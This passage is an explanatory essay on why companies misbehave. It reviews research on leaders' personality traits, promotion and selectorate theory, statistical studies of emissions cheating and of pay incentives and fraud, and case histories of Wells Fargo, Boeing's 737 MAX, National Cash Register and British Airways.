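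A weak correlation between psychopathic traits and promotion can't make anywhere near one in five senior leaders psychopaths. Suppose that psychopathic traits and the qualities that get people promoted both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, and that the 1 percent of people with the most of those qualities reach senior posts. If 1 percent of the population are psychopaths, about 1.9 percent of senior leaders will be. For that share to reach 20 percent, the correlation would have to be above 0.6. Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

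Men with these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders and got slightly better ratings, while women with them were no more likely to become leaders and got worse ratings. Landay and her colleagues also found small curved relationships. In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Landay and Harms suggested that some boldness helps a leader make hard decisions, but too much recklessness and nastiness frightens people without making them more productive.

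Researchers have difficulty persuading companies to take part in such studies, but Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, studied 203 professionals whose employers had picked them for management training. Psychopathic traits were more common among them than in the general public. Those with more of the traits got better ratings for charisma and communication, but worse for teamwork and performance. This suggests that some companies mistake charm for ability, though employees picked for training at a few cooperative companies may not be typical of managers elsewhere.

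Even if psychopathic traits do little to get people promoted, they may matter once someone is in charge. *No Regard for Those Who Need It* found a correlation of 0.24 between supervisors' scores for these traits and how self-serving their subordinates thought they were. A newer meta-analysis, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, linked the traits to worse performance, less willingness to help colleagues and more harmful behaviour at work. All these findings are correlations, so they don't show that the traits cause these problems. A difficult workplace might make supervisors more callous, for instance.

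Günter Stahl and two colleagues applied a standard clinical checklist for psychopathy to six heads of companies caught in famous frauds, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. According to WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite*, all six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. All showed Machiavellian tendencies, a readiness to manipulate others, and two were strongly narcissistic. Their companies also had weak controls and badly designed incentives. Stahl and his colleagues concluded that a leader's character and a company's failings make each other worse. They based this interpretation on six cases chosen because something had gone badly wrong. Critics of a particular AI leader likewise cannot diagnose that person from an average across many managers.

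### Narcissism and bold bets

Narcissists think highly of themselves and want constant admiration. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that they are more likely to become leaders but are no more or less effective than other leaders. Their extraversion explained why they were more likely to lead, so people may choose them for being outgoing rather than for being narcissistic.

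Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick's *It's All about Me* (2007) measured narcissism indirectly in 111 chief executives of American computer hardware and software companies. It used the size of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, how prominently press releases mentioned him, how often he said "I" rather than "we" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive. Companies whose leaders scored highly changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, but on average they performed neither better nor worse than other companies.

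These are also correlations, and the measures are indirect. A huge pay gap may reflect an executive's power over his board rather than his vanity, and his pay might encourage him to gamble. Buying other companies also isn't misconduct. But the study suggests how companies could end up with reckless leaders without wanting them. Suppose a company promotes whichever of ten managers makes the most profit. Five are careful and always make 100. The other five gamble, and each makes either 140 or 60 with equal chances. The two groups do equally well on average, but a gambler will win unless all five gambles fail, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. If the gamble is skipping safety work, the company will usually promote someone who skipped it and got lucky.

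### What managers learn on the way up

In the early 1980s the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed and observed managers at several large American companies, including a textile maker and a chemical company. He reported in *Moral Mazes* (1988) that once managers had reached a certain level, their bosses took competence for granted, and further promotion depended on looking the part, being a comfortable colleague and having a powerful patron. One former vice-president told him that what is right in a company is "what the guy above you wants from you".

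Jackall found that bosses tended to leave details to their subordinates and take credit for their work. A senior manager would set a profit target without saying how to reach it, so he did not have to know about any corners his subordinates cut. If something went wrong, the blame fell on whoever was nearby. Ambitious managers therefore tried to move on before they could be blamed for their mistakes. A manager could look good by "milking" a factory, which meant putting off maintenance and running down its stocks to raise short-term returns. By the time the machines broke, he had a better job and his successor had to explain the repairs.

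Jackall also described an accountant who discovered financial irregularities, kept pressing his superiors about them and lost his job. Managers at other companies mostly thought the accountant had been foolish. In their view, he had made himself dangerous to people above him over something that wasn't his business.

If Jackall was right, a company can end up with ruthless leaders without recruiting ruthless people. Managers who raise awkward questions leave or stop rising, and those who remain learn not to ask. This would be hard to detect with a personality test, because the same person might be scrupulous at home. But his account is an interpretation of interviews and observation. He didn't measure how often milking a factory led to promotion, or how many careful managers did just as well. Dozens of companies refused to let him in, and we can't tell whether they were better or worse than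 those that agreed.

### Whose support a leader needs

While Jackall's managers had to please a boss, a chief executive has to keep the support of enough powerful people. Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has or could gain a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy the coalition may be about half the voters, while a dictator may need only a few generals and officials.

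Suppose a ruler governs 100 families, all of them in the selectorate, and has $100 million a year to spend. Spending it all on flood defences would be worth $4 million to each family, or $400 million altogether. If she needs the support of 50 families, she could instead pay them $2 million each, but they would prefer the flood defences. If she needs only ten, she could pay them up to $10 million each, and they would prefer the money. Paying the ten families leaves the country $300 million worse off than building the flood defences would, even if the ruler is no greedier than when she needed 50.

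With only ten backers, she doesn't even have to hand over all the money. A challenger might offer her backers $10 million each this year to change sides. But next year he could pick any ten of the 100 families, so each defector would have only a one in ten chance of staying in his coalition. Suppose that only these two years matter, that she pays each backer *x* million in both, and that the challenger would pay his own backers *x* next year. Her backers stay loyal if:

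2*x* ≥ 10 + *x*/10

She therefore must pay each of them about $5.3 million a year and can keep about $47 million. If the selectorate had only 20 families, a defector would have an even chance of staying, so the leader would have to pay each supporter about $6.7 million and could keep only $33 million. Leaders are safest when they need few supporters and can easily replace them.

In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith applied this to companies. Thousands of people may own shares, but a chief executive's job can depend on a few directors, senior colleagues and large investors. If he keeps them happy, he may survive conduct that harms workers, customers or the other shareholders. On this view, replacing him with a nicer person would change little, because the successor would need the same people's support. However, small shareholders can sell their shares and regulators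 can fine the company, whereas a dictator's subjects often have no such protection.

The evidence for selectorate theory comes mainly from correlations across countries. Governments that need broader support tend to provide more public goods, but their countries also tend to be democratic in other ways, with a free press and independent courts. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that many of the original findings disappear once one controls properly for democracy. Morrow and his co-authors replied with new tests, which they thought separated the effect of needing broad support from the effects of democracy's other features. Testing the theory in companies would be even harder, because you can't tell from the formal voting rules how many people a chief executive needs to keep happy.

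## Statistical studies of company misconduct

### Garages that pass dirty cars

Private garages in New York State test cars for emissions. A garage that fails a polluting car follows the rules, but it may lose years of the owner's repair work to a competitor. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studies whether competition in this market encourages cheating, using records of 28 million tests that 11,423 licensed facilities carried out between 2007 and 2010.

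The records did not show which passes were fraudulent, so Bennett and his colleagues looked for garages that passed more cars than one would expect from the cars' age, mileage, make and model. A garage may happen to see a few unusually clean cars, but this should even out over thousands of tests. The researchers counted any other garage within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, as a competitor. The average garage had 1.6 competitors.

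The pass rate rose by 0.07 percentage points with each extra competitor, or by 0.09 after the researchers adjusted for the cars and the neighbourhood. Because only about 7 percent of cars failed, a rise of 0.07 points means that, for each extra competitor, garages passed about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The researchers estimated that without nearby competitors, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in a fail over the four years.

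Areas with many garages might simply have cleaner cars or better mechanics, so the researchers also checked whether competition mattered most for the cars on which cheating was easiest. A modern car's computer stores fault codes, which a mechanic can erase just before the test. Erasing them also resets several indicators, which stay unset until the car has been driven for a while. Inspectors may accept two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on later cars, so the trick works better on the older cars.

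| | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All cars and facilities | 0.09 |
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 |
| Model years 2001 and later | 0.00 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Other cars | 0.11 |
| Established facilities | 0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | 0.29 |

Competition raised pass rates only for the older cars, which cleaner cars or better mechanics would not easily explain. It also did not raise pass rates at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police garages, which have no customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch garages, so garages had less reason to please them.

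New facilities responded most strongly to competition, and Bennett and colleagues described them as leading a "race to the bottom". But new facilities with no competitors nearby had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than established ones. On these figures, a new facility becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five competitors nearby, and about 6 percent of all facilities have that many.

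Garages lost business by being strict, because drivers whose cars failed the test were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A failed test can bring in a repair job, but the driver can have the repair and the retest done elsewhere. Keeping a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee running costs over $2,200 a year, about half of which is gross profit for the garage, so a loyal customer is worth far more than the test fee.

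New York fixes that fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 in the rest of the state, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's theory predicts that when prices are fixed like this and customers want leniency, competition lowers standards. It also implies that a higher fixed price should make garages more lenient, but Bennett and his colleagues found no sign of this near the boundary between the two price zones. The extra $16 may be too little to matter compared with what garages earn from repairs.

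Since every garage charged a fixed price, we can't tell from these data whether flexible prices would have protected standards. Bennett and his colleagues also acknowledged that their result does not definitively prove cause and effect, because nobody assigned competitors to garages at random.

### Volkswagen and its competitors

Car makers set their own prices, and some of them cheated too. Volkswagen installed software that reduced its diesel engines' emissions during laboratory tests, a fraud that came to light in 2015. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to Newsweek. The fraud affected nearly 12 million cars worldwide, including more than 500,000 in the United States, and in 2016 the company agreed to pay $14.7 billion to settle the American claims.

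When the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke, Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra of Northwestern University already had roadside sensor measurements of the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of passing cars in Europe. Because the sensors measured cars on the road, software that recognises a laboratory test could not hide their emissions. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes their first analysis, a working paper on 288,350 vehicles. Hu, Chopra and Chen (2021), in *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers' Non-compliance*, used 148,837 vehicles from 42 car makers.

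Hu and Chopra suspected that competition encouraged cheating on emissions, because cleaner engines cost more and perform worse, and buyers can't check a car's emissions. Their working paper linked stronger competition to more violations. According to Vanderbilt's Owen Graduate School of Management, where Hu had moved, the published version found that car makers broke emissions limits more often when buyers could easily switch to rivals' similar cars.

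This is harder to reconcile with Dewatripont and Tirole's main result, because car makers can cut prices to make up for a weaker engine. One possible explanation is that much of the cost of a clean engine is research, a fixed cost.

Stricter limits had a larger effect than competition. In the working paper, tightening the limit by 1 percent raised the probability of a violation by 1.72 percent, almost twice the combined effect of the two measures of competition. The published version used regression discontinuity, which compares cars on either side of a sudden change in the rules, and again found that stricter limits caused more violations.

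However, some of these violations may not involve any new cheating. A car that emits 0.20 grams per kilometre meets a limit of 0.25 but breaks a limit of 0.18, even if its maker has changed nothing. A car can also exceed the limit on the road without any software designed to deceive. Chopra himself distinguished trying and failing to meet a standard from what Volkswagen did, which was to spot weak monitoring and exploit it.

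Volkswagen was probably not the only car maker to use banned devices in its diesel cars. The ICCT, a transport research organisation, reviewed 1,400 laboratory tests of emissions by European governments. In 85 percent of tests on one generation of diesel cars and 77 percent on the next, emissions were high enough to suggest a banned device. So many suspicious results suggest that the cause was pressures or opportunities that car makers shared, rather than unusual leaders at one company. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because in 2021 the European Commission found that BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen had colluded to limit the effectiveness of diesel emission controls.

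### Pay and false accounts

Most research on executives' pay and misconduct concerns accounting. An executive who inflates profits raises the share price for a while, but the price falls sharply if someone finds out. Owning many shares therefore gives an executive more to gain from lying and more to lose, while stock options make the risk more attractive.

Researchers separate these incentives with two measures. Delta is how much an executive's wealth rises when the share price rises by 1 percent, and vega is how much it rises when the share price becomes more volatile. Granting an executive options usually increases both.

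Early studies disagreed about whether paying executives in shares or options was linked to accounting irregularities. Jared Harris and Philip Bromiley (2007) found that companies were more likely to restate, or correct, their past accounts when options made up more of their executives' pay. Another team studied restatements from the same years and found no such link. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, counted ten recent studies of the question. Eight had found some positive link, but they disagreed about which kinds of shares or options were responsible.

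Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker blamed much of the confusion on how researchers chose companies to compare. Researchers usually paired each company that had got into trouble with an innocent company of similar size in the same industry, then used a regression to adjust for other differences. This method can give misleading results if the regression assumes a straight-line relationship that does not hold, or if the paired companies still differ in ways that affect both pay and fraud.

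They started from pay instead. They predicted the strength of each chief executive's share-based incentives from the company's size, growth prospects and board, and the executive's years in the job. Then they paired executives who had similar predictions but different actual incentives, which gave them 4,559 pairs from 2001 to 2005. Within each pair, they compared how often the companies restated their accounts, were sued by shareholders over their accounts, or faced action by the US financial regulator.

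Before matching, companies whose chief executives had stronger incentives faced more lawsuits and regulatory action. After matching, this pattern disappeared, and in some comparisons it reversed. Among pairs whose incentives differed by one step on a five-step scale, 119 companies with the stronger incentives restated their accounts the following year, compared with 153 with the weaker incentives. Shares may therefore have given some executives a reason to report their accounts honestly.

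But a fairly modest hidden difference between the paired executives, such as in appetite for risk, could have explained some of these results. Also, when Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker applied their method to an earlier set of fraud cases, they found more fraud among the chief executives with the strongest incentives.

They had also measured incentives by delta, not vega. Christopher Armstrong and David Larcker then joined two other researchers to compare the two measures. Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting*, studied 2,446 companies between 1992 and 2009. When they looked at delta alone in a regression, it predicted misreporting, as many earlier studies had found. Once they included vega as well, delta made almost no difference, while vega still predicted all three of their measures of misreporting:

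- **Restatements connected with fraud or an investigation.** About 3 percent of companies had one in a given year. Moving from the lowest tenth of vega to the highest raised the probability by about 3 percentage points.
- **Action by the financial regulator.** The average was about 2 percent, and the same move raised it by about 2 points.
- **Unusual accruals.** These are gaps between profit and cash flow that a company's business does not seem to explain. They averaged 12.2 percent of assets on one measure, and the same move raised them by 4.9 points.

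This could explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Executives with a high delta often have a high vega too, so researchers who measure only delta can mistake vega's effect for delta's. Researchers who match executives with different deltas but similar vegas would miss vega's effect. When Armstrong and colleagues instead matched companies whose executives differed in vega, 3 percent of those with the higher vega had a fraud-related restatement, compared with 2 percent of the others.

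The link between vega and misreporting also held within the same company over time, so it does not just reflect lasting differences between companies. But it could still arise because a board became more reckless and chose both a bolder chief executive and more options. The average vega of the top five executives predicted misreporting better than the chief executive's alone, which suggests that finance directors and other senior managers matter too.

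### Options and the safety of workers

Shareholders are the main victims of false accounts, but they may profit when a company neglects its workers. In *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct*, Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) studied breaches of health, safety and employment law at 1,916 American companies from 2000 to 2018. Their data covered 17,831 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). They excluded mining companies, such as Massey Energy.

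When a chief executive's vega was one standard deviation higher, the company had 6.7 percent more violations. A different method, which models the raw counts, gives about 8 percent. The average company had 0.4 recorded violations a year, so a 6.7 percent increase means about one extra violation every 37 years. That is a small change for any one company, but it still matters to the workers who are harmed.

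The link was stronger at companies that had cut spending on overheads by more than expected, laid off many workers or produced a lot per employee. This fits the idea that executives with a high vega save money on safety or overwork their staff. But companies do not publish what they spend on safety, so the researchers used unexplained cuts in overheads as a rough substitute. They also found that companies with more violations were more profitable, although this doesn't show that breaking the law caused the extra profit.

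A change in accounting rules allowed a better test of whether options cause violations. Before 2005, American companies could leave the cost of most stock options out of their reported profits and mention it in the notes to their accounts instead. A new rule made them deduct it. Because this lowered reported profits, many companies granted fewer options, for reasons unrelated to worker safety.

Chircop and colleagues compared the third of companies with the highest option costs per share, which the rule affected most, with the third that had the lowest. They measured how violations changed in each group from 2002–2004 to 2006–2008. Violations in the high-cost group fell relative to the low-cost group by 0.059 on a logarithmic scale, a difference just significant at the 5 percent level.

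Comparing changes rather than levels removes any constant difference between the two groups, but the groups were very different. Companies in the low-cost group averaged 0.9 violations a year, and those in the high-cost group averaged 0.2. The researchers reported that violations had followed similar trends in both groups before the rule, but other events between 2002 and 2008 could still have affected the groups differently.

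The fall also seems too large for the main estimate to explain. By that estimate, a fall of 0.059 would require vega, also on a logarithmic scale, to drop by about 7.4, but vega averaged only 4.8 in the high-cost group. Either the main estimate is much too low or something other than vega reduced violations at these companies.

### Fines and pay gaps

If share-based pay encourages lawbreaking in general, it should also be associated with other kinds of fines. Bouwmeester and Matthaei tested this in *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, using 684 American companies that regulators had fined at least once, for offences ranging from pollution to price-fixing. They reported that a one-fifth increase in the share of pay tied to company stock, for example from 40 to 48 percent, was associated with 16.5 percent more fines. That figure looks high given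 the coefficients they published.

More importantly, the link shrank and was no longer significant once they adjusted for the year. Share-based pay generally rose over the period, so anything else that increased fines over time, such as stricter enforcement, could have produced the original result. Bouwmeester and Matthaei pointed out that adjusting for the year may also remove some of the real effect, because pay changed at many companies at once.

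Two other links remained after this adjustment. Companies had more fines when executives had a higher delta, and fewer when salaries were higher relative to the company's assets. The link with delta may reflect vega, which Bouwmeester and Matthaei did not measure. The link with salaries may partly reflect size, because very large companies pay their executives little relative to total assets and have more places to break rules. The researchers adjusted for total assets, but a simple adjustment may not remove the whole effect of size.

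In *Buying Bad Behavior* (2016), Wei Shi, Brian Connelly and Gerard Sanders studied the pay gap between the chief executive and the managers just below, which they treated as the prize in a promotion contest. They found that companies with larger gaps were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud.

This fits the theory that a bigger prize gives rivals more reason to cheat. But a wide gap may also mean that the chief executive dominates the board, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. The finding is also not evidence about sabotage, because shareholders seldom have a reason to sue when managers undermine each other.

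### Misconduct that nobody detects

Restatements, fines and lawsuits all depend on somebody noticing a problem. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that studies of regulatory action test for misreporting and detection at the same time. Suppose 60 out of every 1,000 companies falsify their accounts, whatever their executives' vega. If investigators catch a third of the offenders with a low vega and half of those with a high vega, they will catch 20 per 1,000 companies in the first group and 30 in the second. The researchers found the same restatement rates, 2 and 3 percent, in their matched pairs, so a difference in detection alone could produce that result.

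Investigators might well catch more offenders among executives with a high vega. These executives have reason to make the share price more volatile, and a sudden fall in the price is likely to attract lawyers and regulators. The result for accruals helps address this problem, because researchers can calculate accruals for every company, whether or not anyone has accused it of misconduct. However, large accruals can also have innocent explanations.

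*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2023) studies former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts carefully, and investors and regulators were suspicious of these companies too. Frauds that began before the collapse were therefore much more likely to be discovered at these companies than elsewhere.

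If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them, then:

normal detection rate = (share of other companies caught) / (share of Andersen's former clients caught)

For example, if investigators caught 3 percent of other companies and 9 percent of Andersen's former clients, that would imply that they normally detect a third of frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and concluded that about 10 percent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 14 percent.

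If the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, more than two-thirds normally go undetected. But if Andersen was an unusually lax auditor and its clients cheated more than other companies, the method overestimates how much fraud goes undetected.

If regulators caught a third of offenders everywhere, researchers would undercount fraud but could still compare companies fairly. But comparisons mislead when the detection rate varies with the factor a researcher is studying. For example, workers who have just lost their jobs may be more willing to report their old employer, which could explain part of the link between layoffs and recorded workplace violations. The studies of garages and car makers largely avoid this problem because test records and roadside sensors cover cars whether or not a regulator suspected anything.

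## Case reports of corporate misconduct under pressure

Statistical studies rarely show who made the decisions or what they knew, but investigators and courts have reconstructed much of this for the four companies below.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Employees of Wells Fargo's Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, had to sell more accounts and credit cards each year. Some met their targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2017 the bank estimated that they might have opened 3.5 million accounts without permission.

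Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), written by the bank's independent directors, describes sales targets that managers called "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked districts by sales, and employees' bonuses and promotions depended on how they did against their targets. Daily targets rose every January, and to meet them bankers listed friends and relatives to sell to and held back accounts from December so that they would count in the new year. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each manager ran between the lines to a whiteboard to report their sales.

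Consultants for the directors tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts that customers put money into. It fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as the targets became harder to reach. It recovered after the targets began to grow more slowly in 2013, and passed 95 percent by 2016. The bank also started looking harder for abuses around 2013, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from slower growth in the targets.

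Employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from their managers more often than they blamed bonuses. Many thought they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom's theory also applies to this pressure, because the threat of dismissal for low sales pushes effort towards sales just as a bonus for high sales does.

Regional managers told Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, and her senior colleagues that the targets were too high and resulted in accounts that customers neither needed nor used. One witness said that Tolstedt was "scared to death" of ending the January campaign in case sales fell for the whole year. Her boss, chief executive John Stumpf, blamed the problem on a few bad employees. In May 2015 managers told a board committee that the division had dismissed 230 people over sales practices, although it had dismissed 1,327 in 2014 alone.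 The directors said they learned the full number, about 5,300 in just over five years, only when regulators announced a settlement in September 2016.

Regulators fined Wells Fargo $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings, seizing $75M in compensation* (2017). Stumpf resigned, and the board dismissed Tolstedt and four other executives. It also cancelled or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, and admitted that the division's senior leaders had known about illegal sales practices and played them down to the board. That year a regulator fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking for life. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received probation.

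The best alternative explanation is that particular managers were to blame. It would fit with misconduct being unusually common in Los Angeles and Arizona, but it can't easily explain why customers put money into a shrinking share of new accounts across the whole division. Shelley Freeman, an aggressive sales manager, ran the Los Angeles region until 2009 and then moved to Florida. By September 2012 customers had put money into only 71 percent of new accounts in Florida, compared with 77 percent across the division. Florida's lower figure is what we would expect if bad conduct follows a manager from one job to the next, though Florida may have differed for other reasons.

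The directors were also judging a scandal that had happened while they oversaw the bank. In a Fortune commentary, *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, Bloxham (2017) argued that their report had failed to get at the root causes. The directors had an interest in blaming Tolstedt, who, on her lawyers' advice, declined to be interviewed. However, the bank's admissions in 2020 support their account of her division.

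### Boeing's race with Airbus

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new plane from Airbus, Boeing's only major rival in large airliners. The MAX was the twelfth update of a model that regulators first approved in 1967, not a new design, and Boeing promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would need little extra training.

The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's Democratic staff used company records and interviews to trace what happened next:

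- **2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, although no rule required it to.
- **2013.** Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. Managers also rejected an extra speed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have meant simulator training for pilots.
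- **2015.** A Boeing employee who checked designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS go wrong. Boeing kept the design.
- **2016.** Two senior managers approved a change that let MCAS move the plane's tail further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this didn't know about the change. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

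On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa crashed after the same kind of failure, killing all 157 people on board.

The committee's staff found many signs of pressure to save time and money. The MAX's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one set of tests. The company gave the chief project engineer stock options in 2016 to thank him for keeping to the schedule. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, wrote to the 737's general manager that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing plane. Pierson later testified that when he told the manager the military would stop production in such circumstances, the manager replied, "The military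 is not a profit-making organization."

Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, and both captains who died had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Some people still blamed the airlines. The Lion Air plane had suffered the same fault the day before it crashed. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew switched off the power to the tail control and landed safely. Their captain did not record that they had used those switches, so the next crew lacked information that might have saved them.

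Honest error and weak oversight probably explain part of what happened. Boeing's engineers may have misjudged how pilots would react, and the FAA may have missed the mistake because it had handed too much of its checking to Boeing's employees. But this doesn't explain the plan to avoid calling MCAS new, which the employees' own notes linked to the burden of certification and training. Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but those notes are Boeing's own records.

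The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, and agreed not to prosecute if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each over 2019 Ethiopian Airlines*. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in mid-air, as the lawyer for the crash victims' families wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). Prosecutors then decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms.

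In 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, including a second fine of $243.6 million. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, though he thought the deal did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable (Reuters via Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). An appeals court rejected the victims' families' challenge in March 2026 (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026) and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction for deceiving the FAA about MCAS.

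Boeing's leaders have not been convicted either. The company removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, but he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined him $1 million for misleading investors, and a jury acquitted a former chief technical pilot of fraud. A Delaware judge has since dismissed a shareholder suit that blamed directors and officers for the problems behind the 2024 blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

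The crashes and the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, over 40 times the two criminal fines combined. In hindsight, shareholders would have been much better off if Boeing had spent more on safety. But two years before the first crash, when nobody knew how much the design would cost the company, Boeing had rewarded its chief project engineer for keeping to schedule.

### Knocking out competitors at National Cash Register

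John Patterson's National Cash Register Company attacked its competitors directly. It made about 80 percent of American cash registers in the early 1890s and about 95 percent by about 1910, according to prosecutors. In 1892 a company publication announced, "We do not buy out; we knock out." The 1915 appeals court opinion, *Patterson v. United States* (Sixth Circuit), shows that the company did both. It bought 16 competitors and closed them down, and its contracts barred the sellers from the business almost everywhere for 20 years or more. It also sued competitors for patent infringement, and there was evidence that it knew some of these claims were baseless.

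In March 1908, Alexander Sinclair, a former National employee, started selling registers in Detroit for a small competitor, the American Cash Register Company. National's district manager, Henry James, responded by offering similar machines at 30 percent of their price and giving Sinclair's customers unusually good terms to replace the machines they had just bought. By June, James reported that he had blocked 25 of Sinclair's sales and replaced nine of his machines. Sinclair gave up in September, rejoined National and used the same methods against American's agents in Toledo.

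In January 1909 James went to work for American. According to one witness, Thomas Watson, National's sales manager and later the head of IBM, told the Detroit staff to use every possible means to put James out of business. James became the prosecution's most important witness.

Executives at head office wrote letters encouraging the attack on Sinclair. Patterson himself had told district managers in 1907 that their first aim was "to keep down competition". He had a near-monopoly and wanted to keep it. His company was in no danger of being driven out of business by more ruthless competitors, so Andrei Shleifer's explanation, that competition makes decent conduct too expensive, does not fit this case.

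A jury convicted Patterson and many of his colleagues of antitrust offences in 1913, and the judge sentenced him to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. The appeals court reversed the convictions in 1915. It held that two of the three charges should never have reached the jury, and that the trial judge should have let the defendants try to prove that competitors had infringed their patents. But the appeal judges found substantial evidence of a conspiracy against competitors, and ordered a new trial. The government never retried the case, and settled for a court order against the company in 1916.

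The defendants argued that salesmen had acted on their own to earn commissions. The law allowed a conviction only for a conspiracy that had continued into the last three years before the indictment. In that period, the defendants counted only 22 attempts by the company's 750 sales agents and salesmen to make American's customers cancel their purchases. A senior manager had also written to every district in April 1909 forbidding the practice. The judges thought he might have written because he had heard that James was preparing a legal complaint. Commissions could explain many of the later incidents, but not the letters from head office in 1908.

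The effect of the attacks is harder to judge. The judges thought National's patents and capable management could largely explain its success. They also suspected that some competitors had used the same unfair tactics.

### British Airways and Virgin Atlantic

British Airways used some similar methods eight decades later. Its rivalry with Richard Branson's much smaller airline, Virgin Atlantic, intensified in July 1991, when Virgin moved its main operations to compete directly with British Airways, according to Macau Daily Times. British Airways staff read Virgin's passenger information on a reservation system and contacted its customers to persuade them to switch. According to The Independent's *Battle of the Airlines*, Virgin's lawyer told the court that Brian Basham, a public relations adviser to British Airways, had planted hostile stories about Virgin in the press, and Branson accused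 private investigators working for British Airways of stealing rubbish bags.

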